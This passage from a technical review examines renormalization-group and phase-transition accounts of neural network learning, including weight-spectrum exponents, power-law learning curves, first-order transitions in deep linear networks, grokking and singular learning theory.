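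The theorems also concern the best possible code, which a trained network need not find. For example, in the runs on handwritten zeros and ones with 20% label noise, learning began only at a $\beta$ of about 3.25, which is above the theoretical threshold. An image affects its noisy label only through the true digit, so the digit is sufficient, and the problem has the same threshold as a pair of coins that agree 80% of the time. Their correlation is 0.6, so the threshold is $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. Wu and colleagues note that a model of limited capacity acts as if the labels were more uncertain than they are. Two descriptions with the same information can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn from, so a network's actual threshold may differ between them.

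The result of Gordon and colleagues would be even harder to carry over to networks, because it requires a buffer, and therefore a notion of distance. *renormalization roadmap*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that networks should suit renormalization but acknowledges that they have no natural measure of locality. If the labels replaced the distant environment as the target, the thresholds would still make sense, but the scaling dimensions would have no obvious counterpart.

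A training experiment gives a further reason for caution. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied a fixed random network of 500 units with a small trainable layer that learned to predict chaotic motion. They trained the layer under 100 settings of the fixed network's parameters and measured how little the learned representation revealed about the setting, with 1 meaning nothing detectable. This invariance rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the rise by about epoch 8. The representation's ability to predict its own future, relative to what single units could predict, first fell, then recovered, with half of the recovery by about epoch 40.

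When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the targets, leaving no temporal structure to learn, the invariance still rose to about 0.85, but the later recovery did not happen. Invariance to a network's parameters differs from invariance under coarse-graining, but the control suggests that tests of either should repeat the measurement on scrambled targets and count only the part of the invariance that disappears when the targets are scrambled.

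## Scale invariance in weight spectra and learning curves

At a magnet's critical point, where the correlation length $\xi$ is infinite, correlations fall off as a power of distance. A power law has no built-in length scale, so doubling the distance divides the correlation by the same factor whether the spins start 10 or 1,000 sites apart. Power laws in neural networks therefore look like a sign of criticality. Researchers have built RG theories on two of them, one in the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices and one in how error falls with more data.

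### The spectrum of a layer

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. Its *spectrum* is the set of eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $W^{\top}W/N$. Each eigenvalue belongs to one input direction and is proportional to how much the layer amplifies the squared length of an input in that direction. If the weights are independent random numbers with a finite variance, the eigenvalues of a large matrix fill a range with a sharp upper edge, and training often pushes some of them well beyond it. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, describe such heavy tails across nearly 7,500 layer matrices from pretrained networks. In the tail, the density of eigenvalues falls off roughly as

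$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min}.$$

The usual estimate of the *tail exponent* $\alpha$ is one plus the inverse of the average of $\ln(\lambda/\lambda_{\min})$ over the tail, so it depends on $\lambda_{\min}$, where the tail starts. Most published values come from WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin that chooses $\lambda_{\min}$ and computes $\alpha$. Doubling all the weights in a layer leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, unlike the covariance threshold of Yang's clustering probe.

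The interpretation of $\alpha$ has changed. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), Martin, Peng and Mahoney expected smaller exponents to mean better models. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), Martin puts the optimum near $\alpha = 2$, with overfitting below it and weaker learning above it. The acceptable range also varies between papers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives it as 2 to 4 and treats larger values as a sign of an undertrained layer, while Prakash and Martin use 2 to 6 in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026).

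### Eigenvalues that multiply to one

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", try to explain why an exponent near 2 should go with good performance. They treat a trained layer as a teacher and average over student matrices that could reproduce its outputs. After several approximations, the layer's contribution to the network's accuracy depends only on its spectrum, and only on part of that. The *trace-log condition* picks out this part. Divide all the eigenvalues by their mean to get $\tilde\lambda_i$, then keep the largest ones, as many as it takes for

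$$\sum_{\text{kept}} \ln\tilde\lambda_i = 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \prod_{\text{kept}} \tilde\lambda_i = 1.$$

Suppose a layer has eight eigenvalues with mean 1: 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Multiplying them in order, largest first, gives running products of 4, 8, 8, 4 and then 1, so the rule keeps the first five eigenvalues and discards the other three. In a real layer the product rarely equals 1 exactly, so the rule makes the cut where the product is closest to 1.

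The product of the kept eigenvalues is the square of the factor by which the layer changes volume in the kept directions, so the rule keeps a set of directions in which the layer preserves volume. Martin and Hinrichs regard this as equivalent to one step of the exact renormalization group, Kenneth Wilson's version of RG, but they also list the condition among their simplifying assumptions. Martin later reaches the condition again from the volume factor itself. His calculation shows that the sum of logarithms measures the change in volume for any set of kept directions, but he still imposes the requirement that volume stay the same.

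The rule discards small eigenvalues and leaves the large ones unchanged. As an RG step, it therefore lacks the main feature of decimation, which changes the coupling between the remaining spins. Applying the rule again to the five kept eigenvalues, on the same scale, keeps all five, so the rule generates no flow of its own. Martin gets the flow from training, which changes the spectrum between measurements.

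### Why the exponent should be 2

Martin's argument for $\alpha = 2$ concerns how the sum of the eigenvalues, which he calls the spectral energy, is spread over the tail. Divide the tail into bands, each running from some value $\Lambda$ to $2\Lambda$. For $\rho(\lambda) = C\lambda^{-2}$, one band contributes

$$\int_{\Lambda}^{2\Lambda} \lambda\,\rho(\lambda)\,d\lambda = C\int_{\Lambda}^{2\Lambda} \frac{d\lambda}{\lambda} = C\ln 2,$$

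which does not depend on $\Lambda$. Moving up one band halves the number of eigenvalues and doubles their size. For any other exponent, the contribution is proportional to $\Lambda^{2-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$ each band contributes half as much as the one below it, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it contributes 41% more. Martin therefore treats $2 - \alpha$ as a growth exponent like those of a magnet, and calls the tail marginal when it is zero.

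The integral is correct for any quantity with this distribution, including, roughly, word frequencies in English, so it does not by itself show that a system is at a critical point. Martin connects it to learning by expanding the layer's quality in powers of the eigenvalues and keeping only the first term, which makes their sum the quantity that matters. But at $\alpha = 2$ the sum of the squared eigenvalues grows in proportion to the largest eigenvalue, while the plain sum grows only as its logarithm, so the terms he drops are not small. By his own calculation, the squares are spread evenly at $\alpha = 3$, so a theory based on them would favour a different exponent.

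Martin's second argument is statistical. The mean of a power-law distribution is finite only if $\alpha$ exceeds 2. Below that, a few of the largest eigenvalues dominate the sum of the eigenvalues, so the sum can differ a lot between networks trained on different samples of data. Martin compares this with disordered magnets at their critical point, where quantities such as the magnetization vary from sample to sample however large the magnet is. This is a better reason to single out $\alpha = 2$, and it suggests why a layer below that value might overfit. It does not explain why training should bring a layer to the boundary, or why a layer well above it should perform worse.

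### Measured spectra

Martin thus derives the even spread by assuming a power-law tail with exponent 2. He claims on empirical grounds that such tails exist, that good layers have exponents near 2, and that the trace-log rule selects the same eigenvalues as the fitted tail. He does not prove that training converges to this state.

His most detailed test uses 30 small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with five random starts at each of six learning rates. At the highest learning rate, the first layer's exponent averaged 2.004. The trace-log rule kept between 10 fewer and 13 more eigenvalues there than the fitted tail, a small difference for tails of roughly 160. Across both hidden layers of all 30 networks, the rule kept more eigenvalues than the fit in all 57 cases with $\alpha \ge 2$ and fewer in the three cases below 2. The two selections therefore approach each other near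 2 in these networks, although in other models they can differ by as many as 50 eigenvalues.

When Martin divided the five tails with exponents near 2 into four logarithmic bands, the energy was not evenly spread. Each band should have had a relative energy of 1, but they had 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80, so the top band held 45% of the total. He suggests that the cause may be sampling effects, the cut-off at the largest eigenvalue, or departures from an ideal power law. Any of these would also make the fitted exponent a poor guide to how the energy is distributed. The match between the two selections depends on how the eigenvalues are scaled. When Martin divided them by their mean, the typical eigenvalue in the tail (the geometric mean) was within about 5% of the value that the trace-log condition requires. When he instead divided the original eigenvalues by the matrix size of 300, it was too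 small by a factor of almost 70. He says it is still an open question why the scales of the theory and the fit should agree.

Experiments on training methods bear more directly on whether $\alpha = 2$ is good for a network. Martin compared AdamW, a standard method, with Muon, which makes each update about equally large in all the directions it affects. After 20 epochs, networks trained with the two methods had similar accuracy on handwritten digits. With AdamW, the first layer's exponent fell below 2 and stayed there while accuracy rose. With Muon, the exponents of the first two layers were near 4. Over 500 epochs, all the exponents of the Muon network drifted towards 2 while accuracy rose slowly. Martin used different fitting options for the two methods, which makes the comparison for the first layer less reliable.

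He then changed the exponents directly with a method called WW-PGD, which adjusts the spectrum after each epoch to push $\alpha$ towards 2. In five runs of 35 epochs, it moved $\alpha$ closer to 2 in all three layers, but test accuracy was about the same as with AdamW alone or slightly lower. If $\alpha = 2$ caused good generalization, accuracy should have improved. In preliminary experiments, the method did restore the accuracy of a badly overfitted network, which would be stronger evidence for a causal role if the method also compared well with other ways of regularizing the same network.

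That overfitted network was trained on handwritten digits in a very long grokking run. It fitted its training data by about step 100,000, reached its best test accuracy at about step 1,000,000, and then lost much of that accuracy. The average exponent approached 2 as test accuracy rose, but fell below 2 only after accuracy had started to drop, so it did not predict this transition. Another of Martin's measures, the number of unusually large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling a layer's weights, rose as soon as the drop began. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that $\alpha$ near 2 does not guarantee good performance and that some very well-trained models have layers with $\alpha$ far above 2.

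Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested the link between exponent and performance independently of Martin's group, also using WeightWatcher. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units to about 97% accuracy on handwritten digits. The layers' average exponents were between 3.8 and 4.8, within the wider range of 2 to 6 but far from 2. They then reset single layers to their initial weights. For some of the later layers, this hardly affected accuracy but moved $\alpha$ far outside 2 to 6. In other cases, replacing a layer's weights with new random ones ruined the network's performance while $\alpha$ stayed near 5.

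A defender of the exponent could explain the harmless resets by arguing that a layer one can reset without harm has learned nothing important, so a high $\alpha$ correctly marks it as untrained. This doesn't explain why ruined networks can have a good exponent. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that a few completely untrained layers have an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 by chance.

They also conclude that power laws usually describe these spectra poorly. The question is hard to settle because the tail of a spectrum can span a narrow range. In a tail of $n$ eigenvalues, the largest is typically about $n^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ times the smallest, so a tail of 160 eigenvalues spans a factor of about 160 if $\alpha = 2$, but only about 5 if $\alpha = 4$. Over a factor of 5, many curves look straight on a logarithmic plot.

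### Conditions that force a power law

A different approach is to ask what would make training scale-invariant in the first place. Zhang (2025), in *When Does Learning Renormalize?*, studies the spectrum of a different matrix. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and let $M = JJ^{\top}$. With squared error and very small training steps, the errors $e$ change as $\dot e = -Me$, so each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $M$ is the rate at which training removes one pattern of error. Zhang groups the eigenvalues into *shells* of equal width in $\ln\lambda$ and describes learning as a flow of error between shells while $M$ itself changes. He states four conditions:

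1. The change in each block of $J$, such as the part that belongs to one layer, depends only on a limited number of neighbouring blocks.
2. At the start of training, correlations between distant blocks are weak enough to have a finite sum.
3. $J$ and its rate of change stay bounded, and the spectrum does not reorganize abruptly.
4. The coupling between two shells depends only on the ratio of their eigenvalues. This is *log-shift invariance*: moving both shells by the same distance in $\ln\lambda$ changes nothing.

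The fourth condition does most of the work. If no position on the logarithmic scale is special, then $\ln\lambda$ must change at the same rate everywhere, so $\dot\lambda = g(t)\lambda$ for some function $g$ of time. To find $g$, Zhang multiplies the loss by a constant $a$. Training then runs $a$ times as fast, and every eigenvalue is $a$ times as large. Writing $v(\lambda,t)$ for $\dot\lambda$, he infers that

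$$v(a\lambda,\, t/a) = a^2\, v(\lambda, t).$$

Substituting $v = g(t)\lambda$ into this gives $g(t/a) = a\,g(t)$, so $g$ must be proportional to $1/t$. Then $\dot\lambda = c_0\lambda/t$, so every eigenvalue in the range where the conditions hold scales as the same power of time, $t^{c_0}$.

The rescaling step needs an assumption beyond the four stated conditions. Training on the original loss and training on the multiplied loss are different problems, and the equation holds only if both obey the same rule $v$. They would not if the data or the starting weights set a time scale. For example, if all the eigenvalues grew by 1% per unit of time, their growth would be uniform on a logarithmic scale but exponential in time, not a power law. Such growth is common when a network leaves a plateau.

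The result also implies less about spectra and learning curves than the term "power law" suggests. All the eigenvalues are multiplied by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the spectrum unchanged, so a spectrum that was not already a power law does not become one. The exponent $c_0$ can have any value, unlike the fixed numbers that define a universality class.

Zhang reports no experiments. He says that ordinary random starting weights satisfy the second condition and that common stabilizing techniques help with the third. He calls log-shift invariance an idealization, like the reversible engine of thermodynamics, but proves that it holds in very deep *residual* networks, in which each layer adds a small change to its input. If the size of the change is $\varepsilon$ and the tolerated error is $\eta$, the required depth is at least a constant times $1/(\varepsilon^2\eta^2)$. With both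 at 0.1, this is 10,000 layers times a constant that he does not compute. The proof also treats the changes made by different layers as nearly random in direction, which is plausible at the start of training but less so once the layers have adapted to the data. The proof does not extend automatically to transformers, and there is no comparable guarantee for networks without residual connections. It also applies only to very deep networks, whereas those in the grokking experiments of Nanda and colleagues and of Manir and Rupa have only one or two layers.

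The third condition matters most for learning transitions because it excludes abrupt changes in the spectrum. Zhang interprets a broken power law as a sign that some condition has failed. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a power law that appears without them would not count against the theory either. Testing the theory would require measuring the couplings between shells during training and checking whether they depend only on ratios.

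### Learning curves from power-law data

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, put the power law in the data from the start. They consider a very wide network trained with random noise until it reaches equilibrium. In the limit of infinite width, its outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and one can split them into independent patterns, or *modes*, numbered $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ Mode $k$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, which measures how readily the network produces that pattern, and the function to be learned has a component $y_k$ along it. Both follow power laws, as they roughly do for many real data sets:

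$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-(1+a)}, \qquad y_k^2 \propto k^{-(1+b)}.$$

After training on $n$ examples, the network has on average learned a fraction

$$\frac{n\lambda_k}{n\lambda_k + \kappa}$$

of mode $k$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the noise. It has learned most of the modes with $\lambda_k$ well above $\kappa/n$ and little of those well below. The boundary is at $k_n \approx (n/\kappa)^{1/(1+a)}$. Adding up $y_k^2$ over the modes beyond it gives the remaining error:

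$$\int_{k_n}^{\infty} k^{-(1+b)}\,dk = \frac{k_n^{-b}}{b} \;\propto\; n^{-b/(1+a)}.$$

The noise adds a second part to the error, and this part falls as $n^{-a/(1+a)}$. For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the two exponents are 1/4 and 1/6, so ten times as much data reduces the first part to 56% of its original value and the second to 68%.

This power-law learning curve requires neither interaction between modes nor a parameter at a critical value. Unlike a critical magnet, the network needs no tuning, because the error depends on $n/\kappa$, so changing the noise only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic plot. The exponents come directly from the data and vary with it.

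### What the flow makes universal

Peraza Coppola and colleagues use RG for the case where the modes affect one another. They add an interaction term of strength $U$ that contains the fourth power of the error and can represent the effect of finite width or a different loss function. One RG step removes the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, numbered from $\Lambda/\ell$ to $\Lambda$, and then multiplies the remaining mode numbers by $\ell$ so that the highest is $\Lambda$ again. Unlike the trace-log rule, this procedure changes the parameters that describe the remaining modes. In the simplest case, $b = 1 + a$, rescaling makes both the ratio $n/\kappa$ and the interaction grow, the ratio as $\ell^{1+a}$, so both are relevant.

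The flow stops at $k_n$, because the network has learned the modes below that point and they fluctuate little. With more data $k_n$ is higher, so the flow stops earlier and $U$ grows less. The learning curves of networks with different $U$ therefore all approach the Gaussian result as $n$ increases. This universality applies to the details of the network but not to those of the data.

The approach is slow. For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, the largest correction falls as $n^{-1/3}$ and the leading term as $n^{-1/6}$. With a thousand times as much data, the ratio of the correction to the leading term falls only to about a third of its former value. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that deviations may be significant for any realistic amount of data. The slope of a straight line fitted to a measured learning curve could therefore differ from the true exponent.

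Two features of networks alter the textbook method. First, the modes are discrete. A step that relabels mode 3 as mode 6 leaves no mode 5, so the theory has to replace the numbered modes with a continuous range. Physicists do the same for a large magnet, but there the physical interaction is local in space, which makes the replacement straightforward. Second, a uniform magnet looks the same from every site, and this *translation invariance* restricts which waves can interact: their wave numbers must balance. The modes of a data set obey no such rule. Their interaction is approximately

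$$U\Big[\sum_k (f_k - y_k)^2\Big]^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the network's output along mode $k$. Each sum ties two factors to the same mode. Depending on whether those two factors fluctuate together in a given calculation, the result can contain one power of $\ell$ less.

The interaction therefore has a *scaling interval* rather than a single growth exponent. In the simplest case, the interval runs from $2b - 1$ to $2b$, which is 1.4 to 2.4 for $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.2$. Every value is positive, so the interaction can still be called relevant, but if the interval included zero, its relevance would be undetermined.

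The rule for the flow also changes with $\ell$, whereas the Migdal-Kadanoff map is the same at every step. The flow therefore has no counterpart to the fixed point at $K^*$, or to the *Wilson-Fisher fixed point*, which gives three-dimensional magnets exponents that differ from the mean-field ones. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find boundaries between different kinds of flow, but the boundaries move as the flow proceeds. The only ordinary fixed point in their theory is the Gaussian one, where the modes do not interact.

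Within its limits, the method makes accurate predictions. In simulations with $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$ and $U = 0.05$, it predicted the error in each mode better than the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it. The largest discrepancies were near $k_n$. A second test used the flow to choose a new noise level and $U$ for a system with 500 examples, so that it would match one with 1,000. The errors of the two systems then agreed mode by mode, while a system with 500 examples and the old settings had larger errors. This is a genuine use of RG because it relates two systems of different size by following their parameters along the flow.

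The simulations use the same kind of idealized problem as the theory, with strong noise and weak interactions. The theory also uses an approximation that makes training and test error identical, so it cannot describe grokking, where the two differ.

### From a power law to a critical point

Power-law curves can arise without a critical point, so a power law alone does not establish that one exists. More specific evidence would be a power law that holds over a longer range as some setting approaches a threshold from either side, as the correlations in a magnet do near $T_c$. Neither the weight spectra nor the learning curves have been measured in this way. Power laws in the sizes of gradient bursts during grokking are also insufficient on their own to establish a critical point.

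The Gaussian theory also predicts that a network learns each mode gradually. Going from 10% to 90% of a mode requires $n\lambda_k/\kappa$ to rise from 1/9 to 9, which takes 81 times as much data. Even if many modes had the same eigenvalue, their combined curve would be just as gradual. A jump at a particular amount of data therefore needs interactions strong enough that progress on some modes speeds up the learning of others. The theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues assumes weak interactions, so it does not cover this case.

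## First-order or continuous: transitions derived in solvable networks

A neural network multiplies the weights of successive layers together, so these weights interact more strongly than the modes do in the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues. This interaction is enough to produce a phase transition in the strict sense, even in a network with only two or three weights.

### Two weights or three

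Take a network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$. Train it to return $x$ unchanged, with inputs of variance 1, so that its mean squared error is $(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$. Then add an *L2 penalty*, $g(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which pulls the weights towards zero much as weight decay does. For a given product of the weights, the penalty is smallest when they are equal, so the best solution minimizes

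$$(1 - w^2)^2 + 2g w^2 = 1 - 2(1 - g)\,w^2 + w^4.$$

When $g$ is above 1, the minimum is at $w = 0$ and the network outputs zero for every input. When $g$ is below 1, the minimum is at $w^2 = 1 - g$, so $w$ grows continuously from zero as $g$ falls, with the mean-field exponent of one half. If we treat the minimum loss as the free energy, its slope in $g$ is $2(1-g)$ below the threshold and zero above it. The slope is continuous but the second derivative jumps from −2 to 0, so the transition is second-order.

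With three equal weights, the loss is

$$(1 - w^3)^2 + 3g w^2 = 1 + 3g w^2 - 2w^3 + w^6.$$

A small $w$ now reduces the error by only about $2w^3$ and adds a penalty of $3gw^2$, which is larger when $w$ is small enough. Therefore $w = 0$ is a local minimum for every positive $g$, and any lower loss must lie a finite distance away. The two minima have equal loss when $w^3 = 1/2$, which gives $w \approx 0.794$ and $g = w/2 \approx 0.397$. As $g$ rises past this value, the best $w$ drops from 0.794 to zero. The transition is first-order because the slope of the minimum loss with respect to $g$ also jumps, from 1.89 to zero.

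Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive the threshold for any depth, along with the larger $g$ at which the non-zero minimum disappears altogether. For the scalar example, their formulas give these values:

| Number of weights | Transition at $g$ | Product of the weights just below it | Non-zero minimum disappears at $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – |
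| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 1/2 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 2/3 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 8/9 | 0.290 |

Between the two thresholds, the non-zero minimum is *metastable*, meaning it is still a local minimum but no longer the lowest one. If an experimenter slowly raises $g$ and trains without noise, the three-weight network keeps its solution until $g \approx 0.472$ and then collapses to zero. Lowering $g$ again does not bring the solution back, because $w = 0$ remains a local minimum down to $g = 0$. This dependence on history, called *hysteresis*, is typical of first-order transitions.

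### Deep linear networks

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove a general version for deep linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. These networks have no transition without hidden layers, a second-order transition with one hidden layer, and a first-order transition with two or more. In the limit of infinite depth, the minimum loss itself jumps as soon as the penalty is positive. As depth increases in the table, the threshold falls towards zero and the jump in the product grows towards 1, approaching this limit.

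The theorems describe the global minimum of the loss for networks with a single output, squared error and an L2 penalty on every layer, and they allow random noise in the hidden units. With one hidden layer, the transition occurs where the penalty strength equals the length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[xy]$, the average product of input and target. In the scalar example this length is 1. For deeper networks, Ziyin and Ueda prove that a threshold exists but give no formula for it.

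These transitions don't require a large network. Ziyin and Ueda sum $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$ over all weight settings and let the temperature $T$ go to zero, so that only the minimum of the loss contributes. The sharpness therefore comes from minimization, as it does when a cluster splits, so there is again no finite-size scaling to test. They consider it an advantage that the result applies to networks of every size.

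Ladewig and colleagues extend the analysis to several outputs, without noise. They assume that the inputs' covariance matrix and the matrix linking inputs to outputs share the same principal directions. The loss then separates into independent copies of the scalar problem, one for each direction. In their example, the links have strengths 0.30, 0.55 and 0.95. As the penalty rises, a network with one hidden layer loses each direction when the penalty passes that direction's strength. A network with two hidden layers loses them in the same order, at about 0.08, 0.18 and 0.37, each time with a jump. This cascade is much like the one that Chechik and colleagues found for the Gaussian bottleneck.

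### Raising the penalty in trained networks

Networks with curved activation functions can follow the same pattern if they behave like linear networks when their weights are small. Ziyin and Ueda trained tanh networks and found a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order transition with two. Because the deeper network's result depended on its starting weights, they trained it from three different weight scales and took the lowest final loss as their estimate of the global minimum. In one experiment with two hidden layers, training from small weights tended to end at the zero solution and training from larger weights at the useful solution, over a wide range of penalties. They warn that the theory may not cover rectified linear units, which have a corner at zero.

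Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, raised the penalty in small steps and started each network from the previous one's final weights. They used hidden layers of 15 units to predict one Gaussian variable from two others. The error and the distance of the weights from zero changed continuously with one hidden layer but jumped with two. (The paper's abstract reverses the two orders of transition.) A second output added a second transition, and networks with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits had five transitions.

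They also found signs of metastability. When they trained each network from a fresh random start instead, the collapse came at a clearly lower penalty. Near the threshold, some of these networks reached the accurate solution and others collapsed to zero. A steep but smooth change in a single minimum would not produce both outcomes at the same setting, so this is better evidence for a first-order transition than the jump alone. Lowering the penalty again in the same network and comparing the two curves would test for hysteresis more directly.

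The later transitions appear to correspond to recognizable knowledge. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, studied handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 128 units. At each of the five main transitions they describe, the network lost its ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks that began at different minima gave indistinguishable curves, and a learning rate ten times higher left the transitions in place. Near one transition, they found a direction in which the error without the penalty curved downwards, as the saddle-point mechanism requires. The experiments support a jump between minima, but they did not vary the width, so they do not test whether the transitions depend on network size.

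### Grokking as a change in single neurons

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a transition in which size does matter. One of their two models learns the function

$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z), \qquad z = w^* \cdot x,$$

where $x$ is a random Gaussian input with $d$ components and $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1, the "teacher". The network has one layer of $N$ hidden units. Its training includes weight decay and random noise, and continues until the weights reach equilibrium. Their distribution is then the *posterior* of Bayesian statistics, which gives the probability of each weight setting after one has seen the data.

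The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi = w \cdot w^*$ between a hidden neuron's weights and the teacher. Rubin and colleagues let the width, the input dimension and the amount of data grow together at fixed relative rates. In this limit, the neurons become independent of one another except through the network's average error, and each has the distribution

$$p(\Phi) \propto e^{-d\,\hat S(\Phi)}.$$

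The function $\hat S$ does not grow with $d$. With $d = 150$, a value of $\Phi$ at which $\hat S$ is 0.1 higher is about three million times less likely, so nearly all neurons sit at the lowest minimum. At first, that minimum is at $\Phi = 0$, where neurons have learned nothing about the teacher. As the amount of data rises, or as the noise or the width falls, two other minima near $\Phi = \pm 1$ drop to the same level.

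Only some of the neurons switch at first. The network's error drives the switching, and each neuron that moves to $\Phi \approx \pm 1$ reduces that error. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of settings, with some neurons in each. Rubin and colleagues compare this to steam condensing in a closed vessel, where each new droplet lowers the pressure that favours condensation. With still more data, the minimum at zero becomes shallower than the others, and all the neurons align with the teacher.

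To test this, they trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The base size had 700 hidden units, 150 input components and 3,000 examples, and the widths ranged from about 90 to 1,400. As the networks grew, the distribution of $\Phi$ approached the predicted one, and the onset of learning for the cubic part of the target became sharper. The predicted transition, at a noise variance of about 0.18 for $\epsilon = -0.3$, agrees with the curves. But the noise levels were 0.05 apart, so the measurement is coarse, and they did not fit a rule for how the transition sharpens with size.

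This model also has the strong interaction that the theory of learning curves lacked. An infinitely wide network treats all cubic functions of the input alike, so it would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part of the target, while the finite networks learned some of it from 3,000. Their neurons can find the teacher's direction from the easy linear part and reuse it for the cubic part.

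The other model performs addition modulo a prime $P$, with hidden units that square their input. The symmetry of the task separates the weights into independent frequencies, and $P$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. For each frequency, weights of zero compete with a non-zero solution that matches the cosine patterns found in trained networks. In a numerical solution for $P = 401$, the mixed state extends from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range. Individual neurons thus change abruptly, but the network's output changes gradually as more of them switch. The improvement is also far smaller than the one Nanda and colleagues saw when their network grokked.

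The link to grokking is also less direct than the title suggests. The calculation for modular addition uses all $P^2$ sums as training data and leaves none for testing. The calculation for the other model replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues therefore added an experiment with only 600 examples. Narrowing the networks from 2,800 to 700 units produced the extra minima, and the narrowest networks also had a long plateau in test loss followed by a sharp drop. The transition and the delay occurred in the same networks, which suggests a connection, but the theory does not derive the delay. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) mentions a rival account that treats grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass. Whether the measured transition is first-order or continuous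 is still disputed.

### Features that become learnable one by one

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) ask what the best possible learner could recover from $n$ examples. A teacher network with one hidden layer generates the examples. Each hidden unit $i$ detects one direction in the input, called a *feature*, and contributes to the output with strength $v_i$. The number of features is proportional to the input dimension $d$, and both go to infinity.

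For each feature, the theory gives an overlap $q$ between the true direction and the learner's version of it. It is the value between 0 and 1 that maximizes

$$\lambda\, g(q) + q + \ln(1 - q), \qquad \lambda = \frac{n v_i^2/d}{\Delta + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a signal-to-noise ratio, $\Delta$ is the noise in the examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains from all the features together. The function $g$ depends on the activation. When $q$ is small, $q + \ln(1-q)$ is about $-q^2/2$. Nguyen and Barbier study activations for which, after removal of a linear part that does not affect the result, $g$ starts with $q^3$ or a higher power. The square is therefore larger than $g$ near $q = 0$, as with the square and cube in the three-weight network, and $q$ has to jump.

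For example, the activation $z^3 - 3z$, scaled to unit variance, has $g(q) = q^3$. The best overlap is zero until $\lambda \approx 1.46$ and then jumps to about 0.65. In the problem of recovering a single feature, the absolute value gives a continuous transition, and the rectified linear unit gives none.

As $n$ grows, the strongest features cross the threshold first. If their strengths fall off as $v_i \propto i^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1/2, the number of learnable features grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2s)}$. Each learned feature leaves an error of order $d/n$. For $s = 1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable features. The total error in this case falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ until all features are learnable, and as $n^{-1}$ after that. Many small jumps thus add up to a power-law learning curve without any critical point.

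Nguyen and Barbier derive these equations with a heuristic method from statistical physics and do not prove them. Simulations with 100 features and 200 input dimensions agree with the predicted overlaps and errors. But the simulations started with the supposedly learnable features set to the teacher's values, so they do not test which features a learner would find from scratch. Networks trained in the ordinary way followed the predicted power laws when their width was close to the number of learnable features, although about 5% of the weakest features stayed unlearned even with a lot of data. An ordinary training method may need a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the ideal learner, because $q = 0$ stays locally stable after a better solution appears.

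### When more data moves the posterior

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains why such switches should be common in Bayesian learning. It compares whole regions of weight space. After $n$ examples, the free energy of a region, meaning minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, is approximately

$$F \approx nE + \lambda \ln n.$$

Here $E$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$, unrelated to the signal-to-noise ratio above, measures complexity and is small if many weight settings near the best one do almost equally well. The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest $F$. With little data, this can be a simple but inaccurate region. With more data, the term $nE$ outgrows the logarithm, and the posterior shifts to a more accurate, more complex region.

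Suppose that the complex region has a loss lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient higher by 2. Ignoring smaller terms and random variation in the sample, the two regions are equally probable when $0.01\,n = 2\ln n$, at about 1,460 examples. The odds are ten to one against the complex region at about 1,190 examples and ten to one in its favour at about 1,720. The typical posterior weights change abruptly because the regions are far apart, but the regions' probabilities change smoothly. If both differences were ten times as large, the switch would happen at the same point over a range a tenth as wide. A true singularity therefore requires these differences to grow without limit, for instance with the size of the network.

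The theory also allows continuous transitions, for example when two favoured regions merge as the data distribution changes. It has no variable for training time. The closest one, $n$, is a reasonable substitute when a network trains on each example only once, but not in grokking runs that reuse a fixed set of examples.

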